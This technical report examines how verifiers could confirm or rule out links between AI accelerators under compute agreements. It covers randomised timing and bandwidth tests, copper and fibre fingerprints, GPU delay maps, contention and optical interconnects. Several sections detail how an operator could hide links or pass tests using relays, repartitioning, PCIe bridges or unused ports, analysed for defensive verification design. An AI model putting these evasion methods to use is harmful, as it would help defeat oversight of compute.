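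Random timing alone makes too few tests overlap. Suppose again that a declared 72-GPU rack is split evenly between two sites joined by a single relay. If the verifier runs a 15-millisecond test on every pair once an hour, each at an independent random time, only about 1.1% of the 1,296 cross-site tests will overlap another test. The relay could pass all the others. The verifier should therefore check whether the few failures occurred when tests overlapped. Sendner and colleagues suggest looking for the same pattern in Tor's archived measurements.

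Testing 36 pairs at once, as in the bandwidth challenge, and choosing them at random is more effective. Even if only four GPUs were at the second site, at least two pairs would span the two sites with 99.94% probability, and a relay built for one pair would fail. Each GPU should be in only one pair per round, because two transfers into the same GPU would share its ports and seem slow even on genuine links. The method can't expose a relay that serves a single distant GPU, because only one pair would ever span the sites.

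### Chips that vouch for each other

Mutual vouching is less of a problem for links than for Tor nodes. EigenSpeed combines many reports into one score per node, so a false report can affect the whole network. A link verifier can judge each link separately, so if two chips with stolen keys report a false link, the reports about honest pairs remain accurate. But an operator with many stolen keys could report a whole cluster that doesn't exist.

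PeerFlow's trusted nodes suggest a partial remedy. Inspectors could examine a few accelerators in each rack, and every other chip would have to pass a test with one of them. The risk, as the attack on EigenSpeed shows, is that the operator could provide genuine links only to the inspected chips. Inspectors could instead pick chips at random after the tests and check that they are in the declared rack and connected as reported. The operator then wouldn't know during the tests which chips to favour.

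### How often to test a link

Tor's paths cross the open internet, so measurements vary even for honest nodes, and using the median prevents a few bad measurements from ruining an honest node's score. But the median also makes cheating easier. If five authorities test a node at random times, and it is fast only 40% of the time, it has a 32% chance of getting a good median, because it needs to be fast in only three of the tests. A chip link has a known speed and should vary much less, so a verifier can investigate every failure. A link that is present only 40% of the time would have only a 1% chance of passing all five tests.

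The schedule must also stay unpredictable after each test. Each authority in FlashFlow tests a node once a day, so a node that has already had most of its tests can slow down until the next day. To prevent this, the verifier can make a test equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one was.

Suppose that tests occur on average every m hours, that a missing link always fails, and that the operator can't restore the link once a test begins. If the operator disconnects the link for a total of H hours, its chance of escaping detection is

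e^(−H/m)

This chance depends only on the total time, so splitting H into many short periods doesn't help the operator. To keep the chance below 1%, the verifier needs

m ≤ H / ln(100) ≈ H / 4.6

The table applies this to a 72-GPU rack. It assumes each test takes 11 seconds, including the time to stop and restart the work.

| Total time disconnected | Average time between tests | Share of the rack's time |
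|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 8.4% |
| 1 hour | 13 minutes | 1.4% |
| 1 day | 5.2 hours | 0.06% |
| 21 days | 4.6 days | 0.003% |

A test every few days would probably catch an operator who moved a rack's links elsewhere for a training run as long as LLaMA's 21 days. Detecting a one-hour diversion would take 1.4% of the rack's time, within the 1 to 2% that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept.

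More frequent tests don't help if the operator can restore the link after learning that a test is about to start. Moving cables by hand takes minutes, but automatic equipment might restore the link in milliseconds. The verifier's nonce passes through the operator's network, so its arrival could alert the operator, who could then delay the nonce until the link is ready. To prevent this, the verifier could send the nonce well in advance and let the chip use a secret random number to choose when to start the test.

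An honest accelerator can also detect when the signal at its port stops. Its root of trust could record every interruption and require a new handshake and speed test before the link carries data again. Moving a cable would then trigger a test. Random tests would still be necessary, because a device already in the path could keep sending a signal to both ports while it diverted the data.

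## Can a physical path be recognised by its own traits?

Manufacturing leaves small random flaws in every wire and fibre, which alter the signals passing through each piece differently. A tester could record a link's physical response, then measure the link again later to check that it is still the same one. Engineers call an object that works this way a physical unclonable function, because even its manufacturer cannot make another with the same flaws.

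This kind of fingerprint could expose a relay between accelerators A and B that a handshake misses, because the operator has to cut into the path to install the relay, which changes the path's response. A match shows only that the path has not changed since someone recorded the reference. If the relay was already there, the reference includes its effects.

### Reflections from a copper trace

Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current in a signal travelling along a wire. It depends on the wire's shape and the material around it, so it varies slightly along the wire's length. Each variation reflects a little of the signal back to the sender, and the reflection's delay shows where the variation is.

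In *A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture Extending Hardware Trusted Computing Base* (2020), Xu, Mauldin and colleagues built a circuit that measures these reflections while the wire carries ordinary data. The reflections can be weaker than the electrical noise, so the circuit repeatedly records only whether the voltage is above or below a reference level, and the share of "above" results gives the voltage. The circuit also shifts the measurement time in steps of 11 picoseconds, which lets it resolve details less than a millimetre long.

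The tests used six copper traces, each 25 cm long, on a circuit board. The reported equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) was below 0.06% at room temperature, 0.14% when the temperature varied between 23 and 75 °C, and up to 0.27% when the board vibrated. The tests did not cover ageing.

Even these rates would be a nuisance in a large rack. If 72 GPUs have 18 links each and the tester checks one wire per link, a false rejection rate of 0.06% gives about 0.8 false alarms each time the whole rack of 1,296 wires is checked, and a rate of 0.27% gives about 3.5. Xu and colleagues expect that combining several wires would reduce the errors sharply, but they had not tested this.

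The circuit also detected tampering. When the researchers replaced the chip at the far end with another of the same model, the reflection from the end of the trace changed sharply. Soldering a wire to the trace left a mark that remained after they removed the wire. The circuit even detected a magnetic probe that did not touch the trace. An operator who inserted a relay would therefore probably disturb the fingerprint.

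The method also works on cables. *Transmission Line Identification Via Impedance Inhomogeneity Pattern* (Wei and Huang, 2019) reports an equal error rate below 0.1% for a coaxial cable only 2 cm long.

These error rates measure the chance that another ordinary wire passes, so they are little help in predicting whether a device built to imitate the right wire would pass. An operator could leave the original cable in A's port and attach the relay at the cable's far end. Most of the fingerprint would then be genuine, and the relay would only have to reproduce the reflection from B's input. Xu and colleagues argue that a stolen copy of the fingerprint is useless away from its own wire, but they did not test a device designed to produce false reflections.

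The prototype also sent data at only 156.25 MHz, whereas a current 200 Gbit/s accelerator lane carrying two bits per symbol sends 100 billion symbols per second, 640 times as many. Such a lane uses four voltage levels instead of two, so the circuit would have to pick out one particular change of level from the traffic. A switch or repeater would end the measurement, because A's signal stops there and a new one begins, so each section of the path would need its own circuit and reference.

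Newer work applies similar physics to tamper detection. *Runtime Detection of Probing/Tampering on Interconnecting Buses* (2021) describes a circuit that monitors the outgoing signal for small timing shifts. Götte and Scheuermann (2025) use reflections to fingerprint a security mesh, a layer of sensing traces that surrounds a protected device. A manufacturer could put such a mesh around the connectors where an operator is most likely to attach a relay.

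### Light scattered back by a fibre

Glass fibre has random variations in density that form during manufacture. They scatter a little light back towards its source, an effect called Rayleigh backscatter, and the pattern of scattering along a fibre identifies that fibre.

An optical fibre can be recognised from a section a few centimetres long. *Low-cost optical fiber physical unclonable function reader* (Yao, Mauldin and colleagues, 2019) reports an equal error rate of at most 0.15% for a 5 cm section and under 1% for 4 cm. *FiberID* (2015) reports 0.06%.

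A laser that sweeps through a range of frequencies can resolve details smaller than a millimetre, but only over one or two kilometres. For longer fibres, pulses can be used instead. In *An Optical-Fiber-Based Key for Remote Authentication of Users and Optical Fiber Lines* (2023), Smirnov, Yarovikov and colleagues sent pulses into a 50 km spool and examined two 400-metre sections, both at least 20 km from the instrument. Repeated measurements of the same section had a correlation of at least 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Measurements of different sections had a correlation of at most 0.26.

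A week later, measurements of one section still correlated above 0.80 with the earlier ones. Smirnov and colleagues attribute the decline to their instrument and leave the effect of external conditions to future work. Their 500-nanosecond pulses were about 100 metres long in the fibre, so the same settings could not identify a cable that runs only between neighbouring racks.

Nadimi Goki, Civelli and colleagues extend the idea from one fibre to a path in *Optical identification using physical unclonable functions* (2023). They combine the patterns from a 26 cm section of each of two connected fibres and convert the result into a string of bits. In their test, all 200 genuine paths matched their entries in a database and none of 25 randomly generated fakes did. In a separate simulation with 4,096-bit fingerprints, two readings of the same fibre differed in 144 bits on average, and readings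 of different fibres differed in 1,994.

The closest study to an accelerator link is a simulation. Velasco, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Trusted Optical Communications with Optical Physical Unclonable Functions and Blockchain*, modelled a 1 km link inside a data centre. One transceiver, the device that converts between electrical and optical signals, identifies the other by the short fibre attached to it. The number of bits in the fingerprint is

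N = 4 × F × L / v

where F is the range of frequencies the laser sweeps, L is the length of the attached fibre and v is the speed of light in the glass. Half a metre of fibre and a 25 GHz sweep give 250 bits.

In the simulation, a 10-millisecond reading had an error probability below 10^−22. That figure covers only the noise in the model, so the measured error rates of about 0.1% for short fibres are a safer guide to real equipment. Data transfer has to pause during the reading for about as long as it does during one bandwidth challenge.

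The reading also needs light to travel both ways along the same fibre, which rules out ordinary optical amplifiers. Links that use a separate fibre for each direction would need a receiver at the sending end. In *Coherent transceiver architecture enabling data transmission and optical identification*, Civelli, Secondini and colleagues (2024) propose a transceiver that both sends data and takes the reading, with a simulated error probability below 10^−10. None of these experiments used an accelerator's scale-up link.

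A replacement fibre would have a different pattern and fail the check. Nadimi Goki and colleagues say that imitating the original with artificial light would be difficult, because the instrument compares the returning light with its own laser, whose phase an attacker cannot predict. But they warn that the digital version of a fingerprint can be copied. If the operator's software does the comparison, it can submit a stored copy. A's root of trust would therefore have to control the instrument and sign a fresh reading.

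The operator can cheat more easily by keeping the genuine fibre and both transceivers and putting the relay between the far transceiver and B. The fingerprint still matches, because it identifies the fibre and the transceiver but not the accelerator behind them. Building the transceiver into the accelerator's package would make this harder.

### Delay patterns inside a GPU

Timing can also identify a chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a test for cloud customers whose GPUs offer no attestation from the manufacturer. The customer runs an ordinary program on the GPU, which contains many small processors. Each processor in turn reads from memory repeatedly, starting each read only after the last has finished. Some processors are farther from a given part of memory than others, so the average delays form a map of the chip.

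The tests covered five rented GPUs. One of them, an RTX 5090 consumer card, ran under full load for six hours at a median temperature of 62 °C while the program made 358 maps. The delays typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, and every map had a correlation above 0.999 with the first. This rules out drift over a working day, but not changes from ageing over years. The test also did not deliberately vary the temperature.

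To test whether readings can identify a card, Alpay and Alpay compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. After they removed differences in average delay and scale, a simple classifier assigned the readings from all 358 processors on the two cards to the right card. But the cards are different products. They cite earlier work for the harder task of telling apart two GPUs of the same model, which a verifier would need to do if the operator swapped one B200 for another.

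A second test identified the type of GPU from the timing of reads that bypass its caches (small, fast stores of recently used data). The V100's processors did not split into groups. The H200's split into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's part of memory took 31 extra cycles. The B200 has two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, and its processors split into two groups of 74. Reads took 278 cycles within a die and 308 between dies, a difference of 30 cycles (15.5 nanoseconds).

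These measurements were all made inside a single package, not across a link between two GPUs, so replacing an NVLink cable would not affect them. But the B200's penalty shows that ordinary GPU software can detect a delay equal to the round trip through about 1.5 metres of cable. A similar program could time reads from another GPU's memory over NVLink, but ports, buffers and switches would add variation that was absent from this experiment.

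The result also shows that a delay is weak evidence of the kind of connection. The H200 is a single die, yet its penalty is almost the same as the penalty between the B200's two dies. A relay that delayed every read equally would leave the pattern's shape unchanged, so a test that removes differences in average delay, as this classifier did, would miss the relay.

The program puts its results and a rough location into a certificate protected by hashes. To locate the B200, 169 computers at known places timed their connections to the server. After discarding one impossible reading, Alpay and Alpay placed the server within 44 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 false locations they tried. They argue that the GPU's fingerprint prevents a server near the declared site from answering for a GPU elsewhere.

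That argument is weak against a dishonest operator. The outside computers timed a network connection to the server. Mapping the GPU once takes about 2.5 seconds, which is long enough to fetch the map from anywhere on Earth. An operator who knew the map could also invent readings that matched it, and the hashes would still be valid. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the certificate is not tamper-proof and describe its checks as suitable for cooperative hosts.

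Other work fingerprints the connections between chips in one package. *InterPUF* (2026) compares signal delays along routes through an interposer, the layer that connects the chips, but tests the idea in simulation. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) uses one part of a programmable chip to disturb the shared power supply and measure the response, which changes if someone has altered a neighbouring part or the interposer. The method needs no signal connection between the parts, but needs a shared power supply and a stored reference. It would suit the two dies of a B200 better than two GPUs in separate packages.

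### Transfers that slow each other

Two transfers that share a link compete for its capacity. Zhang and colleagues measured this on P100 and V100 GPUs by timing how long it took to copy a single 256-byte packet while a second program used the same NVLink. A competing transfer of 4 bytes could lengthen the copy time by more than 10%, and transfers above 256 bytes caused a consistent delay. The effect was stronger between P100s joined by one link than between V100s joined by three.

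A verifier could use this as evidence that two transfers share part of their path. It would have one chip send traffic at random moments and check whether another transfer slowed down at those moments. The verifier needs no stored reference, because it can measure the idle delay just beforehand. For the same reason, heat or a replacement cable should matter little, although the experiments tested neither.

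However, the transfers may be competing inside the GPU rather than on the cable. Zhang and colleagues note that the traffic also shares the circuits that connect the GPU's processors and memory to its ports. On a machine with direct wiring, the verifier could repeat the test with the competing traffic going to a different neighbour. If the slowdown disappeared, the cable or its port would be the likely cause. This control would not work well on a board with NVLink switches, where a GPU uses the same links to reach all its neighbours. The experiments covered only the first two generations of NVLink, without switches.

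A contention test also cannot rule out a relay, since two transfers through the same relay would compete for bandwidth too. An imitating device could add a delay whenever it detected other traffic. The test is more useful for contradicting a declaration. If transfers between two separate pairs of GPUs slow each other even though the declared switches have capacity for both, the pairs may be sharing an undeclared device.

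### Who records the reference

The table compares the four kinds of evidence. Its last column gives the closest that each has come to a current accelerator link.

| Evidence | Effect of a replaced cable | Temperature and ageing | Who could record the reference | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections in copper | Mismatch | More errors between 23 and 75 °C; ageing untested | The chips at both ends, at the factory or on installation | A board trace at 156.25 MHz |
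| Backscatter in fibre | Mismatch | Correlation above 0.80 after a week | The manufacturer or an inspector | Simulation of a 1 km data-centre link |
| Delays inside a GPU | None | Stable for six hours under load | The verifier's program, on a chip known to be genuine | Inside a B200, not over NVLink |
| Contention | Probably little | Untested | Nobody; the tester measures an idle link each time | NVLink 2 |

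For copper and fibre, the reference fingerprint is only as trustworthy as whoever recorded it. Xu and colleagues have the two chips record it at the factory or when a user installs them. Nadimi Goki and colleagues suggest that the network's operator keep a database of its fibres. Both arrangements protect an honest owner from outsiders. A regulator who suspects the owner would need the manufacturer to record the fingerprints of a finished rack, or an inspector to record them on site.

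Velasco and colleagues consider how a corrupt local program could approve corrupt equipment. They propose that a central controller start the first check and compare the readings with a secure store of fingerprints. They also record every result in a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. But a data-centre operator would normally run the controller, and the ledger would also preserve any false readings recorded in it.

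Replacing a cable during a repair requires a new reference fingerprint. An operator could exploit this by reporting a fault, installing a relay along with the new cable, and having the chips record the fingerprint of both as the reference. Sending an inspector to every repair would be expensive. The chips could instead treat a mismatch like an interrupted signal and require new timing and bandwidth tests, which do not depend on the old cable's fingerprint. Between those tests, the chips would use the fingerprint to detect tampering. They could do this almost continuously, since a check in the copper prototype took less than 50 microseconds and ran alongside ordinary data.

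## How could an operator hide a link?

The tests described so far confirm links that the operator has declared. Under a limit on cluster size, the operator instead wants linked chips to look separate. Although a single successful test can establish that two known chips share a link, a failed test doesn't rule one out.

### Why a slow answer proves little

Suppose accelerator A sends a challenge to accelerator B and times the reply.

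1. The round-trip time is the sum of the signal's travel time, B's normal turnaround time and any extra wait.
2. The travel time can't be shorter than light needs to cover the distance twice.
3. The operator can make the extra wait as long as it likes, by altering B or by putting a device in the path that holds the packets back.

The first two premises mean that a quick reply must come from nearby, so timing gives an upper limit on distance. The third means that it gives no lower limit. If B normally answers in 150 nanoseconds and a reply takes 1,000, the cable could be 85 metres long, or 2 metres long with 830 nanoseconds of deliberate delay. Bandwidth has the same problem, since a slow transfer may have crossed a slow network or a fast link that the operator throttled.

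Getting no reply is just as ambiguous, because it could mean a delay, a lost message, a broken connection or a dead device. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) studies this problem in data centres where nobody is cheating but links often drop out briefly. Computers usually settle the question with a time limit. PCIe's limits range from 50 microseconds to 64 seconds, and Borrill notes that none corresponds to a physical property of the link. In the protocol Borrill proposes instead, a completed exchange counts as evidence for both ends, while a missing one leaves the link "in doubt" until other evidence settles the matter. A verifier should also treat the link as in doubt when a test between two supposedly separate chips fails.

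To conclude that A and B are not linked, the verifier has to account for every route out of a chip:

1. A can exchange data only through routes that the verifier knows about.
2. The verifier knows what is at the other end of each route.
3. None of those routes leads to B.

An operator can attack any of these premises, and can also wait until the verifier has finished checking and then change the wiring.

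### Four ways to hide a link

The simplest way to hide a link is to report a working port as unused. NVIDIA's (2025) guide to Fabric Manager, the program that sets up NVLink switches, lists how many ports each switch uses. On an eight-GPU H100 board, two of the four switches use 32 of their 64 ports each and the other two use 40 each, which leaves 112 spare across the board. NVIDIA doesn't support joining two of these boards over NVLink, but an operator willing to modify the hardware might be able to use some of the spare ports. A B200 board has two switches and uses all 72 ports on each, so the operator would first have to disconnect a declared link to free a port.

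The operator can also enable a link after the test. Fabric Manager can power links down and start them again. In larger NVLink systems, administrators can divide the GPUs into partitions. NVIDIA states that GPUs in different partitions have no communication path, but this separation is a setting that can be changed. An operator could declare a 72-GPU rack as nine separate groups of eight, pass an inspection, and merge them afterwards. NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts running work, but the disruption would be minor if the operator did it only once.

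A single check at start-up would miss such a change. NVIDIA's topology check for eight-GPU servers covers only the moment it runs. Borrill describes the same limit in NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, which maps the connections when a program starts and doesn't detect later failures. A link can also restart very quickly. Borrill puts the full start-up sequence for a PCIe link at about 9 milliseconds.

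O'Gara and colleagues describe a third method, which avoids NVLink. The GPU sends its data over PCIe to the host CPU, which passes it on to other accelerators. This can work even if no GPU has been compromised, because GPUs routinely exchange data with their CPUs. O'Gara and colleagues expect a performance penalty but don't quantify it. The measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* suggest that PCIe is about 15 times slower than NVLink without encryption and about 67 times slower with it. The slowdown would be severe if the chips had to combine results at every layer of a model, but much less so if they only had to average their gradients once per training step.

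Finally, an operator can connect two declared groups by altering only a few devices. Each group adds up its own gradients over its declared links. One altered GPU in each group then exchanges the total, piece by piece, with its counterpart over a hidden link, and both groups apply the combined result.

### How much a hidden link can carry

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates the traffic between groups of accelerators that each hold a full copy of a model. Its example is Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, trained on groups of 128 H100s. At two bytes per gradient, each group has to send and receive about 810 GB per step. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so each group needs about 131 GB/s in each direction.

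One NVLink 5 link carries 50 GB/s each way. With a single hidden link, each step would take at least 16 seconds, about 2.6 times as long as normal. With three links, the exchange would fit within the normal step time. Scher and Thiergart also assume that developers could reduce the traffic to 13.1 MB/s by compressing the gradients and exchanging them less often. One link would then have about 3,800 times the capacity needed.

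The table shows how long different hidden paths would take to carry one full set of gradients. The PCIe rates are for a single B200.

| Hidden path | One-way rate | Time for 810 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One NVLink 5 link | 50 GB/s | 16 seconds |
| PCIe without encryption | 51.6 GB/s | 16 seconds |
| PCIe with encryption | About 10 GB/s | 81 seconds |
| Radio at the speed of a 5G phone (500 Mbit/s) | 0.06 GB/s | 3.6 hours |
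| A connection capped at 1 Mbit/s | 0.000125 GB/s | 75 days |

O'Gara and colleagues suggest increasing PCIe's delay to deter operators from using the CPU route. This would slow programs that exchange many small messages, but an extra millisecond would barely affect a 16-second transfer, provided the hardware can keep enough data in flight.

Limiting the rate would be more effective. Scher and Thiergart propose a cap of 1 Mbit/s between groups, which is enough for a finished model's input and output text. But loading Llama's weights at that speed would take 75 days, so they suggest opening a fast connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. The verifier would have to monitor what crosses it, because the operator could also use it to exchange gradients.

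### Accounting for every port

Each chip could sign a statement listing all its ports and naming the device at the other end of each. The verifier would then look for any link that only one end reports, as NVIDIA's topology check probably does. The list has to account for every port on the silicon. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, uses only eight NVLinks, while the H100 uses 18, so a list of eight working ports might leave ten unexplained.

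NVIDIA also supplies a program, nvswitch-audit, that reads the switches' routing tables and counts the links available between each pair of GPUs. In NVIDIA's example of an eight-GPU A100 board, it counts 12 links for every pair. But the operator runs the program and could alter its output. The program also doesn't support B200 boards.

Suppose A and B are B200s on separate boards, which the operator has declared as separate groups. Each GPU has 18 links, nine of which should go to each of its board's two switches. The operator disconnects one link from A and one from B, then joins the two freed ports. Of the 36 ports on A and B, 34 still lead to declared switches and two now lead to each other.

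The verifier can compare the signed lists. It can also have the other GPUs send data to A and B at full speed to check that all their declared ports carry traffic at once. The result depends on which devices give false information and in what way.

| Dishonest devices | What they report | Comparing the lists | Filling all declared ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Link found, because A and B name each other | Not needed |
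| B | A switch on the rewired port | Link found, because A names B | Not needed |
| A and B | A switch on the rewired port | Mismatch, because each board's switches list one connection fewer | Each GPU is 5.6% too slow |
| A and B | An unused port | Looks like one broken link per board | No shortfall, because the unused port is not in the test |
| A, B and one switch on each board | A normal connection on every port | No mismatch | Each GPU is 5.6% too slow |

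If the hidden link leads to an undeclared chip, only A's end will appear in any list, so an honest B can't expose it.

The 5.6% is one link's share of 18. At the rates measured on encrypted NVLink 5, sending 9 GB to a normal GPU takes 13.4 milliseconds. With one link missing, it takes 14.2 milliseconds, which would still pass the 15-millisecond limit used earlier to exclude a network card. The verifier could instead test all eight GPUs on the board and look for one that is consistently slower than the others. This requires at least one honest GPU to do the timing.

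Filling the ports with traffic shows that they have no spare capacity for a hidden peer, but only during the test. An operator could later send hidden traffic through a port that had passed, so the verifier would need to repeat the test at unpredictable times. The test also leaves PCIe free for hidden traffic throughout.

The unused port is the hardest case to judge, because links do break. Borrill cites data from Alibaba in which 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches failed each month. If NVLink failed at the same rate, a 72-GPU rack with 1,296 links would have a genuine failure about every six weeks. A verifier who treated every reported failure as cheating would therefore accuse many honest operators, but accepting every report would give a dishonest operator a steady supply of ports for hidden links.

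### Closing the unused ports

As in a fixed set, a chip could refuse to exchange data with any device that fails a cryptographic check. The verifier would then only have to confirm, through attestation, that each chip runs firmware that enforces this rule, instead of proving that a cable is absent. If a chip lacks the hardware to encrypt its links, O'Gara and colleagues suggest occasional, randomly timed authentication challenges instead, which they expect to be less secure.

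The check would need up-to-date information about stolen keys. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how software in a customer's virtual machine verifies a GPU's chain of five certificates and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any has been revoked. A GPU checking its neighbour would probably have to get the revocation status through the operator's host, which could withhold it. To guard against this, the GPU could connect only after receiving a recently signed confirmation that the certificates are still valid.

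This protects an honest chip from unlisted partners, but it doesn't stop two dishonest chips from communicating, so the bridge described above would still work. Each altered GPU is a listed member of its own group, so its honest neighbours would keep sending it gradients. An impostor with a stolen key could take the place of an altered GPU.

A manufacturer could also disable unused ports permanently, for example by blowing a fuse inside the chip. Ordinary software settings are easier to reverse. When a customer is given part of a server, NVIDIA instructs administrators to block certain links and then start the virtual machine without resetting the GPU again, presumably because a reset would undo the block. If a blown fuse directly cuts off the port's transmitter and receiver, the port stays off even if someone alters the firmware. If the firmware reads the fuse and controls the port itself,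 the verifier still has to trust the firmware.

Permanently disabling a port makes sense when the product never needs it, as with a version of a chip that has fewer links. It is less suitable when a cable has failed, because the owner will want to repair the link. It also doesn't stop the operator from reconnecting the ports still in use to something else.

### What inspectors can add

Inspectors don't have to trust the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose networking equipment with a physical switch that allows either a very low or a normal data rate. The switch's position would be visible to visitors and security cameras. Inspectors would also monitor the supply of cables to make sure that supposedly slow cables aren't fast ones, and might enclose each group of chips in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Scher and Thiergart consider the scheme highly feasible within two years, though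 they acknowledge that inspectors would need to rule out secret communication devices.

Random inspections are much better at finding widespread cheating than at finding a bridge. If two GPUs out of 10,000 form a bridge and inspectors examine 1,000 at random, they have only a 19% chance of picking at least one of the two. For a 90% chance, they would have to examine about 6,800. An operator that had to rewire 100 GPUs would almost certainly be caught by an inspection of 1,000.

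An inspector who traces every NVLink connection still has to consider the other routes out of the server, including the PCIe ports, the network cards and, in some systems, the fast NVLink-C2C connection to the CPU. Some routes are easy to overlook. For example, B200 boards manage their NVLink switches through a device that NVIDIA describes as identical in hardware to its ConnectX-7 network cards. Data programmed at the factory distinguishes the two, so an inspector should check where the device's connections lead instead of relying on its label.

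*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using devices vetted by both sides to record random samples of the traffic between racks, servers or possibly individual chips. The verifier would compare the samples with what the declared work should produce. The devices can't record traffic on a cable that inspectors haven't found. If the traffic is encrypted and the verifier doesn't have the keys, they can measure only its volume and timing.

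The same proposal includes checks for the effects of undeclared work, which might reveal what a hidden link is used for even if nobody finds the link. Declared jobs might run more slowly than they should, or the chips might use more power than those jobs need. A bridge uses little power itself, but the training it supports would occupy the accelerators in both groups.

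## What do optical links change?

Fast electrical signals fade within a few metres in copper, so if accelerator A's copper port is exchanging data at full speed, the device at the other end of the cable must be close. This gives a verifier a little evidence of distance without a separate test. Optical fibre carries the same data for hundreds of metres, and several companies now build scale-up links with it.

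### How far copper reaches

Copper cables must be shorter at higher speeds. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) puts the limit for a passive copper cable at about 1 metre at 224 Gbit/s per lane, roughly the speed of a current accelerator lane, and projects a limit of tens of centimetres at 448 Gbit/s. The simulations in *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) use passive copper up to 2 metres, active cables (which contain chips that restore the signal) up to 5 metres, and fibre beyond that.

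Copper's short reach is the main reason a scale-up group usually fits in one rack. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) estimates that copper limits a group to 72 to 144 GPUs, while optical links would allow more than 1,152.

Even a working copper link is weak evidence that A and B are near each other, because it is evidence only about the device at the end of A's cable. That device could be a relay, or a converter that sends the data on through fibre. An inspector who found an optical converter in an all-copper machine would have reason to ask what it was for, but in an optical machine converters are standard parts.

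### Modules, co-packaged optics and mirrors

A pluggable optical module is a removable device at the edge of a circuit board that converts electrical signals into light and back. Many modules contain a digital signal processor to clean up the signal, which uses power and adds delay. A linear pluggable module omits this processor and relies on circuits in the chips at each end. Slides by Dell show three processors or signal repeaters on a link with a linear module at the network card and an ordinary module at the switch. With linear modules at both ends, only the circuits in the card and the switch would remain.

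*Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on Google's optical equipment, gives a target delay of under 100 nanoseconds for transceivers in machine-learning systems. A signal takes 100 nanoseconds to cross 20 metres of fibre, so on a short link, converting between electrical and optical signals can take longer than crossing the fibre.

Power has been a larger obstacle than delay. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* calculates that a GPU with 14.4 Tbit/s of scale-up bandwidth would need 72 watts for its links at 5 picojoules per bit, about as much as with copper. At 20 picojoules per bit, the links would need 288 watts, and the paper describes higher bandwidths as infeasible at that efficiency.

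Co-packaged optics reduce the power by putting the converter in the same package as the accelerator or switch chip, so the electrical signal travels only a very short distance. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) adds that the simpler electronics reduce delay. In the simulations in *Making Protocol Effects Explicit*, however, large transfers gained from the extra bandwidth, but the small messages sent while a model generates text gained almost nothing, and conversion and error handling could make them slower.

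Co-packaging also helps a verifier by removing the pluggable module, which is a convenient place to hide a relay because it sits between the chip and the fibre, may already contain a processor, and can be swapped by hand. If the converter is inside A's package, an operator who wants to add a relay has to open the package or attach the relay to the fibre.

An optical circuit switch connects fibres with movable mirrors. Light from one fibre strikes a mirror in one array, bounces to a mirror in a second array, and enters another fibre. The switch never converts the light into bits, so it doesn't read addresses or store packets, and it works with any protocol or data rate.

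Google's version, called Palomar, has 136 ports on each side and can connect any port on one side to any port on the other. It changes a connection in milliseconds. Light inside it travels a metre in about 3.3 nanoseconds, so the mirrors add very little delay. Urata and colleagues estimate that an electronic packet switch adds tens or even hundreds of nanoseconds.

### Optical systems in late 2026

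Google has used optical circuit switches to join racks of TPUs since 2020. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian et al., 2023) describes a pod of 4,096 chips in 64 racks. Copper cables join the 64 chips within each rack, and 96 optical links connect each rack to 48 Palomar switches. Mirrors in the switches join these links in pairs, so the signal changes between electricity and light only at the two ends of each connection. Lockwood, in notes on the system, counts 6,144 optical links. Joined in pairs, they make 3,072 connections between chips.

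At the start of each job, software sets the mirrors to form a "slice", the group of chips that will run the job (Jouppi and Swing, 2023). Pods have since grown. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists 9,216 chips per pod for the seventh generation, Ironwood. Google announced the eighth generation in April 2026, and *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives 9,600 chips per pod for the training version, TPU 8t.

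Most pairs of chips in these pods have no direct link, because the definition excludes paths through a third accelerator. The TPU 8t pod is a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so each chip in its scale-up group of 9,600 has direct links to at most six others and reaches the rest through the chips in between.

TPU 8i, the version for serving models, uses a flatter layout. Copper links join chips into groups of 32, and mirror switches join up to 36 groups. Data crosses a pod of 1,024 active chips in at most seven hops, compared with 16 in a grid of the same size.

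Huawei's CloudMatrix384 uses fibre with electronic switches instead of mirrors. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 384 Ascend 910 accelerators and two tiers of switches in 16 racks. Bandwidth between nodes (groups of eight accelerators) is less than 3% lower than within a node, and the delay is less than 1 microsecond longer. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports 6,912 linear pluggable optical modules of 800 Gbit/s, or 18 per accelerator.

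A Huawei presentation by Liao (2025) shows a larger design with 8,192 accelerators in 128 racks. Accelerators in the same rack connect in a mesh, and a single tier of switches joins the racks optically. In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, Leon Liao gives the same number of accelerators for Huawei's Atlas 950, with 16 PB/s of total bandwidth.

NVIDIA's current racks still use copper for scale-up links. An earlier design, the 2023 DGX GH200, was meant to join 256 chips across racks with NVLink over fibre. The Rubin generation uses co-packaged optics in an Ethernet switch for the scale-out network, but its NVLink connections are electrical.

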